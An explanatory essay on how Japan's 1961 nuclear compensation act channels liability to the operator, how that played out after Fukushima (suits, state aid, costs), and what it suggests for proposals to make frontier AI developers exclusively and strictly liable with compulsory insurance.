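# Japan's nuclear compensation law as a model for AI liability

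## How the 1961 Act makes the operator alone liable

Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage, enacted in June 1961, determines who pays when a nuclear installation harms the public. Its two purposes are to protect victims and to help the nuclear industry develop soundly. It makes the operator, the company licensed to run the plant, solely liable. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply of the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's north-eastern coast, and three reactors melted down. Under the Act, the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), became liable for the whole accident, and the companies that had designed and built the reactors owed the victims nothing. Writers who want one company to answer for catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence have mostly used the American and international versions of nuclear law as precedents, but Japan's version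 has been applied to a disaster.

Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm it has caused even if nobody proves negligence or intent. Channeling directs all legal claims for an accident to one party and bars claims against everyone else, so that party has exclusive liability. A right of recourse lets a party that has paid the victims recover money from someone else who contributed to the harm. A liability cap is a legal limit on what the liable party must pay. Suppliers are the companies that design, build or equip the plant, or sell it goods or services.

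### Articles 3, 4 and 5

Article 3 makes the operator liable for nuclear damage that arises from running its reactor. A victim must prove the damage and its cause, but not that the operator was at fault. Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, Japan's ordinary rule for wrongs, the victim would also have to prove intent or negligence, which the drafters thought too much to ask when so much about the technology was unknown. In its review of the compensation system, *原子力損害賠償制度の見直しに係る検討課題について〔２〕*, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which advises the government on nuclear policy, bases the rule on the principle that whoever controls a source of danger is liable for the harm it causes. Japanese law also recognized a rival principle, that whoever profits from an activity should bear its losses. Ichiro Kato, a legal scholar, told an upper house committee in May 1961 that the bill was based on the danger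 principle. The profit principle would also have applied to the companies that earn money from building reactors.

The operator is exempt from liability only if an exceptionally grave natural disaster or social upheaval caused the damage. In that case, the government must take the necessary measures to relieve the victims. The government did not treat the 2011 tsunami as such a disaster.

The Act does not cap the operator's liability. It also forbids an operator to run a reactor without financial security to cover claims, in the form of insurance, a state indemnity agreement or a deposit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Regulatory and Institutional Framework for Nuclear Activities* (2024) puts the required security at ¥120 billion per reactor site, but the operator's liability continues beyond that sum. Masano's *原発にもメーカー責任を* (2015), a briefing paper that Greenpeace Japan commissioned from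 a journalist, reports that the American Price-Anderson Act limits liability, and that the Paris and Vienna conventions and the newer Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC) share Japan's strict and channeled liability but provide for a limit. The Price-Anderson Act also has no channeling rule like Japan's, but Sato's *原子力損害賠償の集中の原則*, an article on channeling, explains that the United States reaches much the same result through contracts that place the economic burden on the operator.

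Under Article 4, the channeling rule, only the operator is liable for nuclear damage. Japan's 1994 Product Liability Act could have made the maker of a defective reactor liable as a "producer", so parliament amended Article 4 that year to keep nuclear damage outside the new law.

Courts have read the article broadly. In a Fukushima ruling reproduced by Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT, 2026), the court held that the Compensation Act displaces Article 709 of the Civil Code altogether. The court reasoned that otherwise people other than the operator could become liable and the limits on recourse would be pointless. Under the ruling, the degree of TEPCO's negligence would ordinarily not affect victims' damages for distress, because TEPCO was already strictly liable.

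Article 4 protects the operator's owners as well as its suppliers. Sato describes a case that followed an uncontrolled chain reaction at a plant of the fuel company JCO. The claimants sued both JCO and its parent, Sumitomo Metal Mining, which owned all the shares. They argued that the drafters had wanted to protect suppliers and had never thought of parent companies. In February 2008 the Mito District Court held that Article 4 protects anyone who is not the operator. Sato considers this wrong, because a large company can now put a dangerous business into a small subsidiary, take the profits and leave the subsidiary with the liability. Sakae Wagatsuma, the civil-law scholar who chaired the committee that prepared the bill, had predicted that companies would set up one small firm per site and let it collapse after a disaster, unless the state compensated victims above the insured sum.

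Article 5 in its present form gives an operator that has paid the victims a right of recourse only against an individual who caused the damage on purpose. A written contract can extend that right to others.

### Why the drafters wanted a single defendant

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission lists three reasons for channeling liability to the operator. Victims know at once whom to claim from. Companies that sell equipment to the plant can trade without fear of ruinous claims. And insurers can offer more cover because they do not insure the same accident several times.

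Kato gave insurance the most attention in his testimony, which the Japan Atomic Energy Commission reprints in a supplement to its review. He argued that if every supplier could be liable, each would buy its own policy. Insurers can cover only a limited amount for any one accident, so dividing that amount among many policies would lower the limit on each. Victims could sue more companies but would not recover more money. If only one party is liable, insurers can commit their full capacity to a single policy. The argument is sound as far as insurance goes, though after Fukushima the financial security of ¥120 billion covered only a small part of what TEPCO had to pay.

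The concern for suppliers came largely from abroad. In the 1950s the United States leased enriched uranium to Japan on the condition that the American government bear no liability for its use. Britain asked for a similar clause before it would conclude the agreement Japan needed to buy a British reactor. In May 1961 the vice-chairman of the Japanese nuclear industry's association told a parliamentary committee that foreign makers feared lawsuits from the Japanese public, and that General Electric (GE) had been especially insistent over a research reactor. Sato concludes from this record that Japan adopted channeling under American and British guidance.

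Masano traces the same pressure through the drafts of the recourse clause, using official minutes and a study of the papers Wagatsuma kept. The first draft, of September 1959, gave the operator recourse against anyone who had caused an accident by intent or negligence. On 16 December an official reported to the Commission that GE, in talks in New York, had called complete immunity for makers an absolute condition. A draft of 28 January 1960 limited recourse against suppliers to intent and gross negligence, and the Japanese side showed GE an English translation. On 10 February the Commission removed gross negligence as well, according to the minutes, to relieve the suppliers' anxiety. Eight days later an executive of Toshiba, one of the Japanese reactor makers, added that stronger recourse would force makers to carry insurance for a reactor's whole life and raise its price. Masano writes for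 a campaign against supplier immunity and infers GE's decisive influence partly from the timing, but the minutes clearly show that the Commission made the deletion for the suppliers' benefit.

Under the 1961 Act, an operator could recover from a supplier or a supplier's employee only for intent, but from any other third party for negligence as well. Parliament abolished the difference in 1971 and required intent in every case. The government gave the example of someone who carelessly collides with a vehicle carrying nuclear fuel and then faces an enormous claim from the operator. Japan amended the clause again in 2014 in order to join the CSC. The amendment replaced "third party" with a natural person who acted with intent, so the statute no longer provides recourse against a supplier company as such. The Act has always allowed contracts to change the operator's right of recourse. A contract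 can preserve recourse against a supplier or, as Sato points out, waive the little recourse that the statute grants.

### The suits against the reactor makers

GE designed all six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and built three of them. Toshiba and Hitachi built the others. Victims who blamed the design therefore knew which companies to accuse, and some went to court to test the 1961 Act's rule that only the operator is liable.

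The Japanese suit began in January 2014 at the Tokyo District Court. ABC News' *Hundreds Sue Makers of Fukushima Nuclear Plant* (2014) reports that 1,415 plaintiffs, only 38 of them residents of Fukushima, accused the three makers of failing to make necessary safety improvements to the four-decade-old reactors. They asked for ¥100 each, about a dollar, because they were challenging the makers' immunity. Business Standard's *Fukushima reactor makers not liable* (2016) reports that there were about 3,800 claimants from Japan and 32 other countries by the time the court rejected the claims in July 2016.

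The Tokyo High Court then dismissed the appeal in a judgment that the Courts of Japan have published. The plaintiffs mainly argued that they had a constitutional right to live free from nuclear fear, which after an accident would include a right to full compensation from whoever had caused it. The judges found no statute or precedent for such a right. The plaintiffs also argued that channeling took away their property, since a claim for damages is property, and that strict liability for the operator would protect victims well enough without immunity for others. The court conceded that channeling restricts victims' claims, but it considered the Act as a whole. The operator's liability is strict, unlimited and backed by financial security, and the court read Article 16 as obliging the state to give whatever aid the operator needs to pay. It therefore considered victims of a nuclear accident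 better protected than victims who must rely on the Civil Code or the Product Liability Act. The plaintiffs further warned that immunity had made the makers careless, but the judges left that to the legislature as a question of policy.

The plaintiffs also asked to use TEPCO's own claims against the makers, under Article 5 or for breach of contract, because a creditor in Japan can sometimes exercise a right that belongs to the debtor. The court refused because a creditor with a money claim may do this only when the debtor cannot pay, and TEPCO's assets exceeded its debts. The state support that secured the victims' compensation was also helping to keep TEPCO able to pay, and so helped block this claim against the makers. Neither court had to decide whether the reactors were defective, because Article 4 already barred the claims.

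In the United States, the makers' protection depended on whether American judges would give effect to Japanese law. In *Imamura v. General Electric Company*, four individuals and six businesses from Fukushima brought a class action in Massachusetts, where GE had its headquarters. They alleged that GE had lowered the natural cliff at the site by over sixty feet to save money, and had put emergency generators and seawater pumps in seaside basements without protection against flooding. The trial court dismissed the case in April 2019 because Japan offered an adequate forum, and the First Circuit upheld the dismissal on 24 April 2020. The plaintiffs objected that no Japanese court could hold GE liable. The appeal judges replied that victims could obtain full compensation from TEPCO, "regardless of which entity ultimately foots the bill". They did not decide whether the Compensation Act binds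 an American court, though they thought Japanese law would probably apply.

A month later the Ninth Circuit decided the question in *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power Co* (2020). American servicemembers who said that the plant had exposed them to radiation had sued GE and TEPCO in California. Californian law would have made GE strictly liable for design defects, whereas Japanese law required the dismissal of every claim against it. California had an interest in compensation for its injured residents, as the American Society of International Law notes in its comment on the case, and Japan had an interest in a consistent rule for the companies in its nuclear industry. The court found that Japan's interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. On 22 May 2020 it upheld the final dismissal of the claims against GE and left the claims against TEPCO to the Japanese courts.

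### The suits against the state

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission reads Article 4 as leaving the government open to suit, although its literal wording makes nobody but the operator liable. Channeling liability to the operator is meant to help victims identify a defendant and to keep suppliers supplying, and neither aim requires immunity for the regulator that licensed the plant. Victims may therefore sue under the State Redress Act, which makes the state liable when officials unlawfully cause harm, intentionally or negligently. Their burden is heavier than under Article 3 because they must prove fault, including fault in failing to regulate.

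For some years claimants succeeded in holding the state liable. The Maebashi District Court was the first to rule this way, in March 2017, in a suit by 137 evacuees, according to Carrier Management. That October a court in Fukushima ordered the state and TEPCO to pay some 500 million yen in the largest of the suits, which had about 3,800 plaintiffs (Fortune, 2017). In September 2020 the Sendai High Court upheld the state's liability in that case and raised the damages to about a billion yen. The judges held that regulators should have foreseen a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres from a 2002 expert assessment, according to the Associated Press' *Japan Court Orders Gov't, TEPCO to Pay in Fukushima Disaster*. But an appeal court reversed the Maebashi ruling, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The appeal court found that the assessment had been a matter of debate and that sea walls would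 not have kept the water out, and it held that TEPCO alone had to pay.

Four of these cases reached the Supreme Court, after three high courts had ruled against the state and one in its favour. On 17 June 2022 the court rejected the state's liability by three votes to one, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association. The majority based its decision, *原状回復等請求事件* (2022), on causation. It reasoned that if the responsible minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to the height that its own consultants calculated in 2008. In that calculation, the water came over the south-eastern side of the site and stood at most about 2.6 metres deep around the main buildings. In 2011 it also came from the east, and stood up to 5.5 metres deep. A wall designed for the smaller wave would probably have let the larger one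 in, so the claimants could not show that an order would have prevented the accident.

One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented and would have held the state liable. Hiroyuki Kanno, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that nuclear power was national policy and that the state, whether or not it was at fault, should bear the consequences of a disaster on this scale even more than the power company. He thought the state should do this through the aid the Compensation Act provides for, and he considered damages for official negligence a separate matter.

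TEPCO could not have used the argument that saved the state, because under Article 3 it makes no difference whether a better wall would have held. In March 2022 the Supreme Court had upheld an order for TEPCO to pay 1.4 billion yen to about 3,700 people, as Lies, Takenaka and Park reported. Later judgments have drawn the same distinction between the two defendants. The Tokyo High Court again found the state not liable on 26 January 2024 (Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, 2024). That December, the Osaka High Court reversed an earlier finding against the state. It accepted that the authorities could have predicted a tsunami of about 15.7 metres but still held that only TEPCO had to pay, according to Jiji Press's *国の賠償責任認めず 原発避難訴訟、一審判決を変更* (2024).

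### Does immunity make suppliers careless?

Masano argues that a maker liable only for intentional harm has less reason to improve its product, and that the risk passes to residents, consumers and the state. On this view, heavy liability makes equipment safer, and a device as dangerous as a reactor needs an unbroken line of responsibility from design to maintenance. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations objected on similar grounds in August 2014, saying that a maker that no claim can bankrupt may neglect to prevent accidents.

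The Japan Atomic Energy Commission briefly answers this objection by noting that operators and suppliers may agree on recourse by contract, so suppliers are not always immune. The statute does allow this, but early practice was different. Masano quotes minutes from January 1960 recording that the Japanese buyer would have no recourse against GE under the contract then being considered, and that operators would in practice give up the right. The Commission cites no contract that preserved it, and a buyer that depends on a handful of reactor makers is in a poor position to insist on it.

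Uetake gave the industry's reply in a lecture that the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum summarises, arguing that without channeling, each supplier must insure against the same accident, which makes projects expensive. Uetake added that businesses stay out of the market if any gap in the protection means a claim could reach a maker, an investor or a parent company. This explains why suppliers want immunity but does not address whether they take less care once they have it, and neither the critics nor the Commission offers evidence of how suppliers behave under different rules.

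The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because channeling still gives victims most of its benefits if the operator can recover from a careless supplier afterwards. Sato criticises the makers' immunity but would keep channeling, and recommends that the operator pay first and then pursue whoever caused the damage. India allows an operator recourse for defective equipment and substandard services. South Korea allows it against suppliers for intent or gross negligence. Japan's drafters included the same rule in a January 1960 draft but dropped it two weeks later.

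## Who paid after Fukushima

TEPCO had no practical recourse against its suppliers, so the money for victims had to come from its financial security, its own resources or the state. To provide this security, an operator normally buys private insurance for ordinary accidents and signs an indemnity agreement with the state for causes that insurers exclude, such as earthquakes and tsunamis. The state therefore paid TEPCO ¥120 billion under the agreement for the Fukushima Daiichi site, but by July 2026 TEPCO had paid out almost a hundred times that amount.

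Under Article 16 of the Compensation Act, when claims exceed the operator's security, the government is to give the operator whatever aid it needs to pay them, if the government considers this necessary for the purposes of the Act and parliament grants the powers. The article does not set the amount, form or repayment terms of the aid, so in March 2011 nobody could tell from the statute whether TEPCO would get a loan, a grant or nothing.

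### Why TEPCO was not exempt

The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, so TEPCO had some ground for invoking the Act's exemption for exceptionally grave natural disasters. But officials had long read the exemption as covering only disasters beyond human imagination, and other countries had recorded earthquakes of similar or greater strength since 1950. There was also a political reason not to exempt TEPCO. Two weeks after the accident, Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, said that social conditions ruled out an easy exemption.

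TEPCO soon had its own reason not to pursue the exemption. In May 2011 it asked the government for help, and it accepted the government's condition that it set no upper limit on compensation in advance. One of its shareholders sued the state for refusing the exemption, but the Tokyo District Court rejected the claim in July 2012, finding the government's narrow reading of the exemption reasonable.

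### The compensation corporation

In August 2011, parliament settled the form of the aid by creating the Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation. It added decommissioning to the corporation's name and duties in 2014. When TEPCO asks for funds, the corporation redeems special bonds that the state has given it and passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims. TEPCO and the corporation must agree on a business plan, which ministers approve. In 2012 the corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half of the votes.

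The Board of Audit, which examines the state's accounts, reviewed the scheme in November 2026. *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that, by the end of March 2026, TEPCO had paid ¥11.68 trillion in compensation and had received ¥11.50 trillion from the state through the corporation. The state therefore initially supplied about 98 per cent of the money. TEPCO (2026) lists further assistance from the corporation in each month from August to November 2026.

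The corporation repays the state out of its yearly profits. Most of its income comes from two charges. All nuclear operators pay the first, a general contribution that has totalled ¥194.6 billion a year since the 2021 financial year. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion of this, and the other operators together pay nearly twice as much. Only TEPCO pays the second, a special contribution that depends on its financial results. High fuel prices pushed the company into loss in 2022, so it paid no special contribution for that year. It paid ¥230 billion for 2023 and ¥40 billion for 2025. The corporation also receives state money for storing contaminated soil, and it is supposed to sell its TEPCO shares eventually.

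By the 2024 financial year these sources had returned ¥3.58 trillion to the treasury, leaving ¥7.92 trillion of the money already advanced still to be recovered. The Board of Audit calculated that the state would recover the full ¥15.4 trillion bond limit in the 2050 financial year if TEPCO meets the targets in its business plan, or in 2065 if the special contribution and the share price stay at their 2025 levels. The difference is mostly due to the share price. The government plans to raise ¥4 trillion by selling its TEPCO shares at ¥1,500 each, but at the 2025 financial year's average price of ¥614.9 they would raise about ¥1 trillion. TEPCO's own contributions would come to about ¥5.1 trillion in the first case and ¥5.6 trillion in the second, or roughly a third of the total.

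### How victims claimed

Few victims had to go to court for compensation. The Compensation Act lets the government set up a reconciliation committee after a nuclear accident, and the one appointed in April 2011 issued guidelines on which losses TEPCO should compensate and how to calculate them. For the distress of evacuation, for example, the guidelines set a starting amount of ¥100,000 a month per person. The guidelines are not binding, but TEPCO based its claim forms and standard payments on them. A victim who disagreed with TEPCO's offer could sue or go to a settlement centre, where lawyers mediate for free.

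TEPCO paid most of the compensation through claims made directly to it. Its September 2026 progress report lists about 3.4 million claim forms from individuals and 592,000 from businesses and other organizations. The settlement centre had received 32,426 applications by the end of July 2026 and closed 31,686. Of those, about 79 per cent ended in a full settlement. These settlements were worth about ¥367 billion, or around 3 per cent of all TEPCO had paid.

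The centre could not force TEPCO to accept its proposals. The town of Namie applied on behalf of some 15,000 residents, and in 2014 the centre proposed an extra ¥50,000 a month for each of them. TEPCO kept refusing, and the centre gave up in 2018. TEPCO also initially decides what to deduct from compensation. From May 2025 it deducted ¥433 million in public subsidies from payments to businesses hurt by import bans on Japanese seafood, although the economy ministry had told it that the subsidies were not meant to cover losses. It later accepted that the deductions were unnecessary.

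Lawsuits mattered mainly because they changed the guidelines. In December 2022, after final court judgments had awarded evacuees more than the guidelines provided, the committee widened compensation for distress. TEPCO estimated that 1.48 million people qualified for about ¥385 billion in total, and by March 2026 it had paid 1.37 million of them. Most had never sued. Litigation was slow. MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026) lists eight high court judgments, covering 1,904 people, that became final only on 22 January 2026. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that in September 2026, fifteen years after the accident, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 of 221 claimants, an average of less than ¥900,000 each.

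### The bill and who has borne it

TEPCO had paid ¥1.33 trillion by late October 2012, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012). The total reached about ¥6 trillion by 2016 and ¥11.74 trillion by 31 July 2026. About a third of the 2026 total reimbursed public bodies for decontamination and for storing the soil they removed, rather than going to people who had lost homes or businesses.

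TEPCO expects to owe ¥13.76 trillion in the end. Its estimate in October 2011 was ¥1.01 trillion, and it has since revised it upward more than twenty times. Financial security or a liability cap based on the early estimates would have been too low by a factor of more than ten.

In December 2023 the government put the total cost of the accident at ¥23.4 trillion. Of this, ¥15.4 trillion was for compensation, decontamination and soil storage, which matches the limit on the state's bonds. The other ¥8 trillion was for decommissioning the reactors. The Board of Audit warned in November 2026 that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*.

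TEPCO's shareholders lost heavily. Their shares had closed above ¥2,100 on the day before the earthquake, and the new shares issued to the corporation diluted their holdings. But they kept some of their investment, which a bankruptcy would probably have wiped out, and the company's lenders and bondholders kept their claims. The government had a defensible reason for avoiding bankruptcy, because holders of a Japanese power company's bonds have a priority claim on its assets and would have been paid before the victims.

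Electricity customers pay much of the rest. Operators may include the general contribution in their regulated prices, so households in Osaka or Fukuoka help to pay for an accident at a plant that never supplied them. TEPCO may not pass the special contribution on to its customers. In 2020 the government also began to collect ¥2.4 trillion through grid charges, spread over forty years. It argued that operators should have been saving for accidents since the 1960s and that past customers had therefore paid too little. Customers who have switched to a supplier without reactors also pay this charge.

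Taxpayers bear the interest, part of the storage costs and the risk that the shares never reach their target. The state borrows for a year at a time to redeem the bonds, so its interest bill was small while Japanese rates were near zero, totalling ¥50.8 billion up to March 2026. The Board of Audit estimates that at that month's average rate of 1.287 per cent, interest would cost ¥101.9 billion a year, nearly as much as the ¥107.5 billion of TEPCO's general and special contributions for 2025. The Board did not include this interest when calculating its recovery dates.

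Channeling gave victims a single defendant, TEPCO, but TEPCO did not bear the cost alone. Victims did not have to wait for it to earn the money for their compensation.

### Did unlimited liability deter TEPCO?

J. Mark Ramseyer, a scholar of Japanese law at Harvard, argued in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (2012) that unlimited liability had been a weak deterrent from the start. The Act did not cap TEPCO's liability, but under company law its shareholders could lose no more than their shares. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it could owe, so the threat of them does not fully deter it. In Ramseyer's view, TEPCO could build on a dangerous coast because most of the cost of a meltdown would fall on others.

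The point can be put in a formula. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an accident, *H* the harm it would do and *W* the firm's wealth. Society's expected loss is *p* × *H* a year, but the firm's expected cost is

*p* × min(*H*, *W*),

because it can never pay more than it has.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year (*p*) and would cause ¥10 trillion of harm (*H*), and that the firm has ¥2 trillion of wealth (*W*). The expected loss is ¥10 billion a year for society but only ¥2 billion for the firm. A precaution that halves *p* therefore saves society ¥5 billion a year and the firm ¥1 billion. If the precaution costs ¥3 billion a year, the firm will refuse it even though society would gain. The firm would need more than ¥6 trillion of wealth for the precaution to save it more than it costs.

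The invented figure for wealth is close to TEPCO's real one. The company's last annual accounts before the accident showed net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion, a fraction of the compensation alone. If a firm expects the state to rescue it, its shareholders may keep part of *W* even after a disaster, which lowers the expected cost further.

Michael Faure and Jing Liu, who study liability law from an economic point of view, judged the Japanese rule more favourably in *The Tsunami of March 2011 and the Subsequent Nuclear Incident at Fukushima* (2012). They prefer unlimited liability to the caps in the international conventions, though they find the compulsory financial security far too small. The two views are compatible. In the illustration, a cap of ¥120 billion would cut the firm's saving from the precaution from ¥1 billion a year to ¥60 million. Unlimited liability gives a large firm a much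 stronger reason to take care than a low cap does, but that reason still weakens once the harm exceeds the firm's wealth. Larger compulsory insurance would help further if insurers charged safer plants less. However, the state provided the tsunami cover, and it had little of an insurer's incentive to price sites according to their relative risk.

Ramseyer's argument lacks evidence that anyone at TEPCO reasoned this way. A firm might also neglect a sea wall because its managers think a great tsunami is too unlikely to plan for. In that case they have underestimated *p*, and a richer firm with the same beliefs would make the same mistake. The best evidence on what TEPCO's managers knew comes from a suit by the company's shareholders.

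### The suit against TEPCO's directors

Shareholders in Japan can sue directors on the company's behalf when the company does not, and any damages go to the company. According to USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, such suits are fairly rare because claimants have no American-style right to obtain the other side's documents. A group of TEPCO shareholders brought such a suit in 2012.

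In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives, including former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, to pay the company ¥13 trillion. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) reports that the judges found the four knew a large tsunami could cause a serious accident and could have prevented the disaster if they had taken the scientific data more seriously. TerraDaily reports that the sum was meant to cover TEPCO's costs for compensation, clean-up and dismantling the reactors.

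The award was close to meaningless as compensation, because four individuals could never have paid it, but it may have had more value as a deterrent. In the illustration, a director with ¥500 million to lose would save only ¥250,000 a year by halving the chance of an accident. Because the company pays for the precaution, even a small personal stake could lead the director to choose safety when that isn't in the company's interest. Personal liability might therefore correct some of the weakness that Ramseyer identified, even though a director is far poorer than the firm.

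In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court removed that prospect, at least on these facts. It held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of the size that struck, despite the government's 2002 earthquake assessment, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, cancelled the whole award and dismissed the shareholders' own appeal, in which they had raised their demand to ¥23.4 trillion. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled by late 2026. In March 2025, the Supreme Court had already finalized the acquittal of two former executives in the only criminal trial over the accident.

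The reversal weakens Ramseyer's account of what happened, but not his account of incentives. If the managers had no good reason to expect such a wave, limited liability isn't needed to explain why they failed to act. But the courts have disagreed about the same 2002 assessment, and the District Court's findings are consistent with a company that knew of a danger and put off the expense of addressing it. TEPCO was strictly liable, but its managers owed nothing unless they had been careless.

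### The debate over a cap

The accident convinced the electricity industry that it could not accept unlimited liability. In 2015 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission set up an expert panel to review the Act, and the industry asked it for a cap, with the state paying for damage above it. Japan was then opening its retail electricity market to competition. Operators had been able to recover their costs through regulated prices. They argued that without that assurance, neither they nor their lenders could plan around unlimited liability. A cap would also define in advance what the state owed, which Article 16 does not do.

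Opponents replied that a cap would weaken the incentive to invest in safety and that the public would not accept it so soon after Fukushima. The level of the cap was also hard to choose. A low cap would shift most of the cost of a disaster to the state, while one high enough to cover another Fukushima would give operators little of the certainty they wanted. If parliament failed to fund damages above the cap, victims would have no one to claim them from. Some members of the panel doubted that a cap would be compatible with victims' constitutional property rights.

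The panel kept unlimited liability, and so did the amendment that parliament passed in December 2018, which mostly changed procedure. Operators must now prepare and publish a plan for handling compensation before any accident. The state can lend them money for early payments to victims, and if mediation fails, a victim has a month to sue without a time limit barring the claim. These provisions came into force in January 2020. Parliament left Article 16 vague and did not raise the financial security.

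## Proposals to concentrate AI liability on developers

Cristian Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed that developers, the companies that train AI models, should alone be liable for catastrophes caused by their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. This exclusive liability would be strict and capped, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout took the design from American nuclear law and does not discuss Japan, so the comparisons with the 1961 Act below are not Trout's.

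### The trigger, the liability rule and the cap

The rules would apply only to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout leaves the exact test open. Legislators might use a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, a type of threat such as biological weapons, or harm to particular targets such as critical infrastructure. Japan's Act needs no such test because it covers any nuclear damage from running a reactor, however small. With AI, the parties could spend years disputing whether an event nearly became a catastrophe. Until a court decided, victims would not know whom they could sue, which is the uncertainty channeling is supposed to prevent.

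Even under strict liability, a developer could argue that claimants had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses. Trout's main argument for strict liability is that developers can prevent catastrophic harm more cheaply than anyone else, though other writers dispute this. Trout adds that a model that causes a catastrophe will have exposed its victims to far more risk than they imposed on its developer.

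The case for exclusive liability is largely the insurance argument that Ichiro Kato made to Japan's parliament in 1961. Trout adds that having only one defendant would reduce litigation.

Trout gives several arguments for the cap. A company can't pay more than it has, so a cap well above its wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would increase what it stands to pay. Without any cap, premiums would be prohibitive. AI may also benefit people who never pay the developer, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable. Trout also argues that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would probably just reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

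Care here means the precautions a developer takes with each model, and activity means how much it trains and releases. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $400 billion of harm, and that it or its insurer can pay the full amount. Its expected cost is $400 million a year without a cap and $200 million under a $200 billion cap. A precaution that halves the chance of harm saves $200 million a year without the cap and $100 million with it. The cap changes the developer's decision only if the precaution costs between $100 million and $200 million a year, because the developer would buy a cheaper precaution and refuse a more expensive one either way.

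Trout is therefore claiming, in effect, that few useful precautions fall in that range. The paper offers no evidence for this, and gives $200 billion only as an example. The claim could easily be wrong, because there is no obvious limit to how much a developer could spend on safety research. Lower activity is also not necessarily harmful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests that competition is probably making developers release products faster and more widely than is good for society.

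### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance would be compulsory partly because developers could be unable to pay the damages they owe. Trout also expects a "winner's curse", in which the companies that get furthest ahead are those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make even optimistic developers pay now for a remote and disputed loss. Requiring every developer to buy cover also means that insurers are not left with only the riskiest customers.

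Trout's most ambitious claim is that insurers would act as private regulators. Insurers often have little reason to do this, because competitors can copy the safety research they pay for and customers who dislike inspections can go elsewhere. Trout thinks AI catastrophes would be different because the risk is so large that insurers would have to pool their capital, which would remove the competition, and developers could not go without cover. With no past claims to rely on, the pool would have to work out how accidents might happen and inspect the companies it insured.

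The precedent is American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactors in the United States. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000. Accident data later showed that the insurers had been closer. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe from very little data, but weaker evidence that they will bear the cost of one. Policy limits protect the pool from the largest losses, and its maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation.

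Trout has since become less worried about developers' ability to pay. The 2025 article considers whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurance that any company holds. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay, though such a bill might bankrupt several start-ups. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. The article gives more importance to the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from one company's safety research.

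Under one proposal, a few frontier developers would each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The policies would have to cover attacks on infrastructure and biological, chemical and nuclear harms, which insurers usually exclude. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. They would be encouraged to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they did not, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool.

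The article also gives a new reason for strict liability. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to reduce harm to save money.

### What insurers will cover

The market does not yet supply this insurance. In January 2026, Trout reported in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers had started to exclude AI risks from their policies, while start-ups and a few specialist insurers were offering cover for them. Trout works for one of these start-ups but did the underlying research before joining it. OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for lawsuits over harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

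Existing insurance policies probably cover most everyday AI failures, such as a chatbot's false statements. But they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer between $120 million and $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford if insurers would sell it.

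Even $20 billion of insurance would be only a tenth of Trout's $200 billion cap. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure what private companies cannot and charge developers a premium that reflects their risk. The premium would work like a tax on dangerous activity, and the state could spend the money on safety. Setting the premium would be hard because the state would have to price the risks that insurers had declined to price. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help but accepts that they need considerable work first.

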